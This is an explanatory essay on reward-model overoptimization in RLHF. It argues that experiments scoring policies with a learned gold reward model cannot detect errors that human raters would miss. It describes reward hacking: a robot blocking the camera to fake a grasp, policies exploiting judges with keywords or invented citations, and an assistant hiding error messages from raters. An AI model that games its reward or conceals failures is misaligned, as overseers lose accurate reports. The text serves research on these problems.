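# Why overoptimization experiments with a learned gold reward model miss human blind spots

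## Reward models, overoptimization and human blind spots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on human judgments of their outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores new outputs. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce outputs that score higher.

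Researchers use reward models because human feedback is slow and costly to collect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used one to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people could grade, so human raters judged less than 1% of it and the learned reward model scored the rest.

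The drawback of this shortcut is that the policy is optimized for a model's score. If optimization goes far enough, the score keeps rising while the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. This is overoptimization, an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, and Lambert distinguishes the two in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores from the reward model on fresh prompts too, so the problem lies in what the reward model measures.

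### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the standard recipe for text. Their raters read a Reddit post and two short summaries of it and picked the better one. The researchers collected about 65,000 such comparisons and trained a reward model on them with a loss that comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to output y for prompt x. If the rater chose A over B, the loss on that comparison is

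loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 50%, and if A leads by 2 points, it is 88%. With that 2-point lead, the loss is 0.13 if the rater picks A and 2.13 if the rater picks B, and training adjusts the scores to make large losses rarer. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Because only differences between scores matter, adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and researchers can choose any zero point.

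The formula has a prompt, two outputs and a choice, but no term for whether the chosen output was correct. A reward model that fits its data perfectly therefore predicts raters' choices perfectly, whether or not those choices are correct.

### Optimizing against the score

There are two common ways to put a reward model to use. The simpler one, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's parameters alone: draw n outputs for the same prompt, score them all, keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, over many rounds of generating outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not reward the raw score alone. They used

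R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy produces y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the policy they started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An output that has become much more likely than it used to be has to earn that with a better score. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to the sort that the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve the most trust.

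Averaged over the outputs of the current policy, the logarithm in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y drawn from π of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ].

KL is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. In one series of runs by Stiennon and colleagues, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 raised KL from 3.8 to 9.4 and then to 19 nats.

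*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots its results against d, the square root of KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance. For small changes, moving a policy twice as far in the same direction roughly quadruples KL and doubles d.

For best-of-n nobody has to estimate KL from samples, because there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For any output, u is the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, the probability density at u is n·u^(n−1) times as large. The KL divergence from the starting policy is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n draws, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

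For n = 1,000, KL is ln(1,000) − 999/1,000 = 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, and d is about 2.4. KL is 1.2 nats at n = 8 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. Each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the starting policy.

The formula is strictly an upper bound on the KL. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the true KL can be lower. Their smallest counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n sampling can at most produce the better output every time, which gives a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true KL when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is usually a safe assumption for paragraph-length answers but not for one-word answers.

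Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further in KL than best-of-n does for a similar effect on the score. The same KL therefore reflects different amounts of optimization in the two methods, so comparing amounts of optimization by KL is sound only within a single method.

### Four verdicts on one answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a common supplement helps with migraine. The chatbot fluently answers yes and cites a clinical trial, with authors, journal and year, but the trial does not exist. How good this answer is depends on who or what judges it, and we need separate names for four verdicts.

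**Rater judgment (H)** is the verdict human raters reach under their actual working conditions, which can leave them little time. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors watched clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to compare them. A rater with a few minutes per answer and no reason to search for the trial may well prefer this answer to a vaguer, honest one, so H is high.

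**Verified quality (V)** is how well the answer does what the designers wanted, judged by a better check than the ordinary rater's, such as a known correct answer or an expert without a time limit. A librarian who looks for the trial will not find it, so V is low.

**The proxy reward model (P)** is the reward model that the policy is optimized against. If the raters whose comparisons trained P rewarded citations and rarely looked them up, P's score will also be high.

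**The gold reward model (G)** is a second learned model that experimenters treat as the true standard in place of human raters. Gao and colleagues used one in 2022 because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They found that as P rose, G rose at first and then fell. How G would score the invented trial depends on what G learned from, and what a curve of G can reveal about such cases is debatable.

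The gap between H and V in this example is plausible. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public on pairs of answers by chatbots with web search. For about 800 of the conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, and they added the counts to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.29), and citations to irrelevant pages with almost as many (0.27). This is a correlation, and the votes express personal preference more than a judgment of accuracy, but it is the pattern one would expect if many voters gave credit for the presence of a citation without checking it.

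Other raters behave differently. *SciArena* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of its platform for questions about scientific literature favoured citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of that platform's comparisons, in which researchers had access to the cited sources, and found that more citations slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning. In a second, much smaller dataset, expert raters penalized answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list. Raters, questions and interface all differ between these studies and Search Arena, so they cannot show which difference changed the preferences. They do show that H reflects the judgments of particular people in a particular setting, not those of humans in general.

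### Blind spots, artifacts and noise

A blind spot is a systematic error in which raters approve a certain kind of output that fails the better check, so H is predictably high and V is low for outputs of that kind. The invented trial exploits a blind spot if raters regularly approve outputs with such citations.

A reward-model artifact is a feature that a reward model scores highly but human raters would not. The raters' judgment is sound, but the model has learned it badly. Stiennon and colleagues show samples from a policy they deliberately overoptimized against an early reward model. One summary described a man who wanted to take up gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, and many summaries ended with some variant of "pls halp". Readers need no expertise to see that these summaries are flawed. A language model used as a judge can have the same sort of fault.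 In one training run surveyed in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:" because the judge tended to approve anything that opened like reasoning.

More comparisons or a larger reward model should bring P closer to H and so remove artifacts, but neither fixes a blind spot. If the raters approve invented trials, a reward model that copies the raters more accurately will more reliably give those trials high scores.

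Both should be distinguished from random rater noise, meaning mistakes that follow no pattern. Such noise is common even among carefully trained raters. Those trained by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues built noise into their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. A later paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), measured labelling mistakes of 5% to 10% and found that mistakes at that rate did little harm in most games but serious harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

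Noise is mostly tolerable because it averages out. If 101 raters each independently pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, the chance that the majority gets it wrong is below one in ten thousand. But if each has a 70% chance of preferring the answer with the invented trial, the majority is almost certain to be wrong, and adding raters makes this even more likely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about a possible shift in judgment among raters who work under stress. The paper offers this shift as a hypothesis, without measurements, but the statistics hold for any error that raters share.

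A second reason to keep noise separate from systematic error is that a policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this difference on decimal arithmetic by corrupting an exact checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but left final accuracy about the same. They then made the checker accept any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it, continued to do mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write imitation code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an uncorrupted checker.

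These faults were planted on purpose in an automatic checker, and human raters do not judge by detecting keywords. Random noise is not always harmless either. Gupta and Joshi point to studies in which it lowered final accuracy when the training budget was fixed. But the asymmetry does not depend on who makes the error. Optimization can find any pattern in what a judge wrongly approves, provided the policy already produces it occasionally.

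The classic case with human judges comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project as the paper by Christiano and colleagues. A robot was supposed to grasp objects, and human evaluators watched video clips and chose the better attempt. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping because the evaluators saw only one angle and had no good cue to depth. H was high and V was low. The reward model had correctly learned what the evaluators approved, so the failure was not an artifact of the reward model. More clips from the same camera would not have helped. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

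That blind spot was easy to find once someone suspected it, and easy to fix. But no simple visual cue like the white lines would expose a wrong step in a long proof or a bug in a thousand lines of code. When a policy is optimized hard against a learned reward model, does it exploit errors that human raters would catch, or errors that they would approve? Can an experiment distinguish the two if a second learned model does the scoring and no human rater sees the outputs?

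## The 2022 experiment that replaced human raters with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure overoptimization closely enough to predict it, and researchers still use their design. Others had already seen the effect, including Stiennon and colleagues in their gymnastics summaries. But noticing that a policy has gone wrong is much easier than plotting how its quality changes with optimization. Such a curve needs measurements at many strengths of optimization, and Gao and colleagues wanted curves for reward models of different sizes and for different amounts of training data.

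Human raters are poorly suited to measuring such a curve because neighbouring points on it differ very little. If raters prefer one policy's outputs to another's 52% of the time, it takes about 2,400 comparisons to reduce the margin of error (at 95% confidence) to two percentage points, the gap between 52% and chance. A single curve may have dozens of points. Gao and colleagues therefore built a synthetic version of RLHF in which a reward model replaced the human raters.

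### The set-up

The experiment copied the setting of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to follow written instructions. The gold model was that project's reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, whose count is the usual measure of its size). The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, which the researchers had first trained to imitate human-written answers.

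A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the researchers marked the one with the higher score as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons. They set 10,000 aside for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, without giving the policies access to the gold score. They scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

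The labels were deterministic. If answer A had a gold score of 0.51 and answer B had 0.50, the label was A, just as if A had led by 3 points. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier. Labels from a deterministic gold model never contradict each other, so they are more consistent than labels from any real group of raters.

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so to make the scores comparable, the researchers shifted every model's scores to give the starting policy an average of 0. They then scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 0.5 means half a standard deviation better than the starting policy's average.

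For best-of-n, the researchers drew only the largest batch of outputs and used it to calculate the expected score of the best of n for every smaller n, instead of drawing a new batch each time. An output that loses to thousands of others may still be the best of a random ten, so the calculation needs gold scores for many outputs per prompt, which was affordable only because a model supplied them.

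### Two laws and their peaks

As optimization went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two short formulas fit the gold scores well. With d for the square root of KL, as before, they are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, which is 0 at d = 0 by definition. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the formula to measurements, and they differ between the two methods and can differ between proxies. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimization pays off and β is the rate at which the payoff erodes. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty, for which the same letter stood earlier.)

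Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, and the gold score there is α²/4β. One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the score peaks. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β times that distance.

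Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These values are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The peak is then at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats, or about 150 samples per prompt:

| Samples (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, drawing 60,000 answers per prompt gives a worse gold score than drawing 10. The score would fall back to the starting policy's score of 0 at d = 4, or about 24 million samples.

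For reinforcement learning, with illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when d = exp(1.5), about 4.5. This peak is very sensitive to β because β is inside an exponential. If β drops by a quarter, to 0.15, the peak moves to d = 10.3 and rises to 1.55.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different forms on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But the main alternative with a finite slope, which replaces log d with log(1 + d), did much worse at predicting later measurements from earlier ones.

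The most convincing evidence for the best-of-n law is a prediction made in advance, since a formula chosen to fit existing data may not fit new data. The researchers settled on the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples. The gold scores followed the predicted curve, though sixty times as many samples increase d by only about 30%. The check on the law for reinforcement learning was weaker. The researchers fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the resulting curve with the later part, but they had not chosen the form of the law before collecting the later data.

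They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. These grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line did not predict them well.

### What moved the peak

With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score began to fall, and the score peaked higher. The coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of α worked for every proxy, and only β fell as proxies grew. A developer in this setting could therefore use the laws to estimate how high the gold score will get with a proxy of a given size.

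More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. A reward model that has learned nothing gives both answers the same score, and its average loss is log 2, or 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on held-out comparisons only to 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times reduced it to 0.684 and left the gold score after optimization unchanged. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and improved the gold score substantially. Proxies of different sizes had about the same threshold, which surprised the researchers because it contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

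The 6-billion-parameter policy did not exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, although Gao and colleagues had expected a more capable policy to do so. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The pattern was similar with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are very weak by today's standards.

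The comparison between optimization methods depends on the measure used. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning used roughly ten times as much KL as best-of-n. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first gained less gold score for the same gain in proxy score, but then reached a higher peak gold score.

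The KL penalty had surprisingly little effect on the gold score at a given KL. The researchers left the penalty out of most runs, and when they varied its strength, the curves of gold score against KL lay on top of one another. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower KL, which stopping early would also have achieved. The proxy score was higher at any given KL in the penalized runs, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

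This finding came up in the comments on a forum summary of the paper, which its first author posted under the username leogao. One commenter pointed out that it implies a penalized policy and an early-stopped one at the same KL must be different policies, since their proxy scores differ, and the gold model just happens to score them the same. One of the researchers guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL and that the extra steps exploit the proxy further. But the researchers had seen the result disappear under other training settings and were less confident in it than in the rest of the paper.

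### Regressional and extremal errors

To explain why a gold curve would rise and then fall, Gao and colleagues borrow an existing classification of the ways Goodhart's law operates and match two of its categories to the two coefficients.

A regressional effect arises when the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise. Picking outputs with high proxy scores then partly means picking outputs with lucky noise. If X is the gold score, Z the noise, both follow normal distributions and both average zero, then an output with proxy score p has an expected gold score of

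p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, the fraction is 0.8, and an output with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1.6. The expected gold score is lower than the proxy score but keeps rising with it. In the laws, this gap corresponds to the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α.

The gold labels contained none of the random rater noise described in the previous section, so this noise is the proxy's imprecision in reproducing the gold model.

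This kind of noise cannot produce a peak, so the fall must have another cause, unless the noise breaks the assumptions. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to extremal effects. Optimization pushes outputs beyond the range of the proxy's training data, where patterns from training no longer hold. If longer answers were better throughout that data, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and a policy can then lengthen its answers well past the point where length helps. The researchers had seen policies do this in other InstructGPT experiments. They think β mostly measures extremal error, and they take its decline in larger proxies to mean that larger reward models are more robust.

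This reading is plausible, but fitting the curves does not test it. Causal effects, a third category, would look much like regressional effects in this data. For instance, informative answers may tend to be long, so a proxy learns to reward length, even though making an answer longer does not make it more informative. When a commenter on the forum doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly, the reply was that part of the regressional effect separates cleanly and the rest is "a bit blurry".

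The reading does lead to a prediction about iterated RLHF, in which developers periodically collect fresh labels on the current policy's outputs and train a new reward model. Suppose the policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, α and β stay the same from round to round, and distances add up. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k such rounds give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the optimization into k equal rounds, with fresh labels for each, adds βd log k to the gold score of a single round. With the illustrative coefficients α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a single round to d = 8 gives a gold score of 0.67, while two rounds of d = 4 give a total of 1.78. Fresh labels would therefore reduce the loss that comes from β but leave α unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. The fresh labels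 would also come from the same gold model, so the calculation covers only how closely the proxy matches that model.

### What the experiment left out

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it doesn't test whether the labeller is right. Overoptimization can also come from a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, for example when raters choose an output that only appears to be what they want. The paper's example is the robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball. In the synthetic setting, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so this mismatch cannot occur.

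Sample answers in the paper's appendix show the definition's effect in practice. The prompt is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers from the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's highest score went to a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was higher than the sponge answer's, but its gold score was −0.34, so the gold score reflects this ordinary overoptimization. But among 30,000 answers, the proxy scored highest an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, the highest of all the answers shown.

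On this prompt, the gold score rose between n = 10 and n = 30,000 even though the answer changed from a sponge, which is correct, to a pothole, which is wrong. One riddle cannot show how often this happens, and the researchers note that scores on single questions are much more erratic than the averages. No one asked human raters, who would probably have chosen the sponge, so the error may well be an artifact of the gold model rather than a human blind spot. The gold score doesn't reveal either kind of error.

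The paper also warns that the results might not apply to real raters because reward models may be substantially correlated. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. Imitating a large GPT-3 model may be easier for a small one than imitating people, and the two may make errors on the same outputs. Lambert similarly calls the gold-label setup "another proxy" and expects overoptimization in real models to look slightly different.

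The experiment did not capture the last of the Goodhart categories, the adversarial effect, in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws may break down once policies can. Nearly all their measurements also came from a single environment, although they saw visually similar curves in WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser.

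The forum summary is blunter than the paper about how much it matters what the experiment leaves out. In it, leogao writes that the mismatch between labels and human intent "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want.

A reply in the same discussion divides the problem into three gaps:

- The train–test gap: a reward model is less reliable on outputs unlike those it saw in training.
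- The data–model gap: a reward model does not reproduce even its training labels perfectly.
- The intent–data gap: the labels may not reflect what people want, because raters approve things that only look good to them with the information they have.

The first two gaps are between a reward model and its labeller, and the synthetic experiment contains both, with the gold model as the labeller. The third gap, between the labeller's verdict and verified quality, is where human blind spots belong. The same reply expresses doubt that regularization, which includes measures such as keeping a model simple, can close all three gaps. It may help a great deal, but it fails if the simplest rule that fits the labels is a bad one, or if the labels are wrong. For example, a rule like "approve whatever would look right to the rater" could be simple and fit the labels perfectly.

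## Why the gold curve cannot show which errors people would miss

A reward model can overrate an answer for two reasons. It may have learned the raters' preferences badly, or it may have learned them well from raters who were wrong. If all scores are on one scale, with the starting policy's average at zero, the proxy's total error is the sum of the two:

P − V = (P − H) + (H − V).

P − H is the fitting error, the amount by which the proxy's score exceeds the raters' judgment, and it includes reward-model artifacts. H − V is the rater error, the amount by which the raters' judgment exceeds verified quality, and it includes blind spots. Because raters choose between outputs rather than score them, H is the score that would predict their choices under the Bradley–Terry model, and V is the score that would predict the choices of the better check.

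The equation holds for any numbers, and it is useful because it shows what an experiment leaves out. Gao and colleagues had no raters and no better check, so they measured neither H nor V and used the gold model's score, G, for both. The equation then becomes P − G = (P − G) + (G − G), and the rater error, G − G, is zero whatever the policy does.

One defence is that experimenters may stipulate that G is the truth in a synthetic world, and many do. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets two gold reward models "define true quality". *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which used a gold model to score stories, describes its result as optimization toward "a specified learned reference, not direct human adjudication". This is a legitimate way to study how a copy departs from its original, but it cannot show where the original is wrong, just as grading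 an exam with a key assumed to be correct cannot show errors in the key.

### The size of an error and its content

If people are about as easy to imitate as a gold model, which Gao and colleagues doubted, then P − G in the synthetic experiment is still a fair estimate of the size of P − H in real training, for a given proxy and number of comparisons.

One could argue more broadly that all labelling functions should behave alike. Human raters and a gold model each provide a rule for choosing between two outputs. A reward model trained on a limited number of choices from either one will be imprecise, and optimization will exploit that imprecision.

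There is good evidence for this where the size of the effect is concerned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, start from a model in which every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A labeller compares M pairs of responses, each response has a probability p of being a candidate answer to a given prompt, and the policy may move at most K nats of KL from where it started. They prove that the average gold reward cannot then rise by more than

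σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The ceiling rises with the square root of KL until KL reaches log(1 + 2pM). After that, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain. With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising at 8.7 nats, where it is 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues ran the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. A law of this form fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

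The theoretical model represents each response only by a random number, with no properties such as length or truth. If a law derived from random numbers fits the gold scores of a real reward model this closely, the curve mainly reflects the amount of data and optimization.

The objection is right about size, but this makes the curve worse evidence about raters, because if careful raters, gullible raters and a gold model would all produce the same curve, nobody can tell from it which of them did the labelling.

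Wang and colleagues' results show how much the content of a proxy's errors can vary while the gap between proxy and gold scores stays about the same size. They built proxies from three families of pretrained models and trained them all on comparisons from one pool labelled by the gold models. For reinforcement learning, they chose one proxy from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family that predicted held-out comparisons equally well, with 79.8% accuracy. Then they trained the same small Qwen policy against each. By the end, 41% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score with the Qwen proxy, and 43% with the Llama proxy.

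The two runs went equally wrong by that figure, but their policies behaved differently when the researchers asked about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels, towns and other things. The policy trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% of its answers, up from 83% before training. The policy trained against the Llama proxy did so in 17%. It had learned to avoid answering, and left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

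The evasions and the inventions received nearly the same gold scores, although the inventions are harder for a person to notice. A reader can see that a question has gone unanswered, but has to search to discover that a town does not exist. No human raters took part, so we can only guess that they would have objected to the evasions and let many of the inventions pass.

### Four cases with two curves

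The scores in this table are invented. Each row gives the average scores of a policy's outputs after heavy optimization, on a scale where the starting policy scores 0.

| Case | P | G | H | V | Measured gap (P − G) | Fitting error (P − H) | Rater error (H − V) | Total error (P − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
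| C | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

In case A, the policy's outputs resemble the "pls halp" summaries. They get a high proxy score, but everyone who reads them dislikes them. In case B, the outputs are just as bad, perhaps full of invented clinical trials, but raters prefer them to what the policy wrote before training.

An experimenter who has only P and G plots the same point for A and B, but the difference matters a lot to a developer. In case A, raters need to read only a few dozen outputs and they will report that something has gone wrong, whereas in case B they will report that training is going well.

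Case B requires a gold model that is harder to fool than the raters, which is quite possible. Wang and colleagues found that answers adopting a user's wrong suggestion got gold scores 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower than those that did not, while the proxies scored the two about the same. A gold model that penalizes such errors makes the curve fall, but the fall does not show whether a hurried rater would have noticed them.

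Cases C and D also have the same gold curve. In C, optimization improves the outputs by every standard. In D, the raters overrate the outputs, and the gold model has learned to overrate them too. The gold score therefore rises to 1.5 even though verified quality falls below that of the starting policy, and the experiment shows a worse policy as an improvement.

The gold model of Gao and colleagues learned from human comparisons, so it presumably contains some human errors, but as part of the standard used to score policies. Using such a model therefore does not ensure that the experiment detects those errors. If G has inherited an error, a policy that exploits it earns a higher gold score, as in case D. If G has not inherited it, the gold score may fall, but then the result looks like an ordinary artifact, as in case B. A real gold model will have inherited some of its raters' errors and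 not others, and its average score mixes the two.

Averaging in a second gold model would not remove an error that both models share. The two that Wang and colleagues averaged agree closely, with a correlation of 0.925 on ordinary outputs, but this could be because both are right or because both learned the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates two kinds of shared error. If all evaluators overrate every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the error is harmless because the same answer still ranks highest. But if the shared error depends on the answer, it survives averaging, as it does among human raters, and a policy can exploit it.

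Choosing judges from unrelated model families reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes policies that learned to make wrong answers more convincing to a judge with no reference answer, and notes that such errors can carry over to judges from other families.

One might still hope that the measured gap is at least a bound on the total error. To check this, split the total error around G instead of H:

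P − V = (P − G) + (G − V).

The experiment does not measure G − V, which can be positive or negative. In case D it is 2, so the total error is 2.5 even though the measured gap is only 0.5. If G instead gives −0.5 to outputs that raters and the better check both score at 1.5, the measured gap is 2.5 and the total error is only 0.5. The gold curve is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the total error.

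### The gold model extrapolates too

G − V is likely to be largest on heavily optimized outputs. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their curves mostly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. The gold model can have the same problem, because it is also a reward model trained on comparisons between ordinary outputs. As the policy moves further from those outputs, the comparisons become a worse guide to what it writes. The gold score is therefore least reliable at the far end of the curve, where overoptimization appears.

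Although the policy is not optimized against G directly, optimizing it against the proxy can still push it towards G's errors, because the proxy learns from G's labels. If G wrongly prefers some feature in the labelled comparisons, the proxy learns that preference as if it were correct, and optimization then pushes the policy towards that feature. This happens only to the extent that the proxy has learned G's errors.

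*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model in a synthetic experiment and as the target of an attack in a separate experiment. In the synthetic experiment, the researchers used it to label the comparisons and determine which answers were bad. In the attack, they trained a policy to write answers that this model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They paired these answers with ordinary ones that the target scored lower, and asked people which were better.

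The human judges reversed the reward model's preference in 83% of the pairs. The reward model had given high scores to answers such as long texts with gibberish in the middle. A language model with 405 billion parameters judged answers from the same attack and reversed the preference in only 24% of pairs. An experimenter using the language model as the gold standard would have missed most of the failures that people saw.

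These numbers come from a deliberate search for weaknesses, not from ordinary training. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the same reward model for three times as long as gave the best results, people preferred the response that the reward model had ranked lower in 24% of pairs. Attacks on one of the two Nemotron reward models they tested also did not work on the other. So a gold model can have large errors that an ordinary run seldom exploits. These errors are also artifacts, since people could recognize the gibberish.

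### When the reward model fits raters perfectly

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves formally that the rater error can remain even with a perfect reward model. The paper studies raters who want the right thing and reason sensibly but see only part of what happened.

In their model, an AI system goes through some course of events s, and the rater sees only a record of it, o(s), such as a log file. Different courses of events can leave the same record. The rater has a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that s′ is what happened given the record o. If V(s) is the true value of what happened, the rater's judgment is the value they expect:

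H(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) · V(s′).

The rater then chooses between records by the Bradley–Terry formula, with H as the score. Lang and colleagues show that if each course of events always leaves the same record, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons recovers H up to a constant. It favours the policy with the highest average H. The fitting error is then zero, so the total error is H − V.

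Their main example is an assistant that installs software. It has already installed a driver, which is worth 1, and can try to install a second package that needs the driver. This works half the time. If it works, the total value is 11. If it fails with an error message, the value is −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user dislikes having errors hidden from them.

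When the log does not mention the second package, the rater considers two explanations equally likely. Either the assistant stopped after the driver (worth 1) or it hid a failure (worth −5). The rater's judgment of a silent log is therefore −2. This gives three policies to compare:

| Policy | True value (V) | Rater judgment (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try the installation and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
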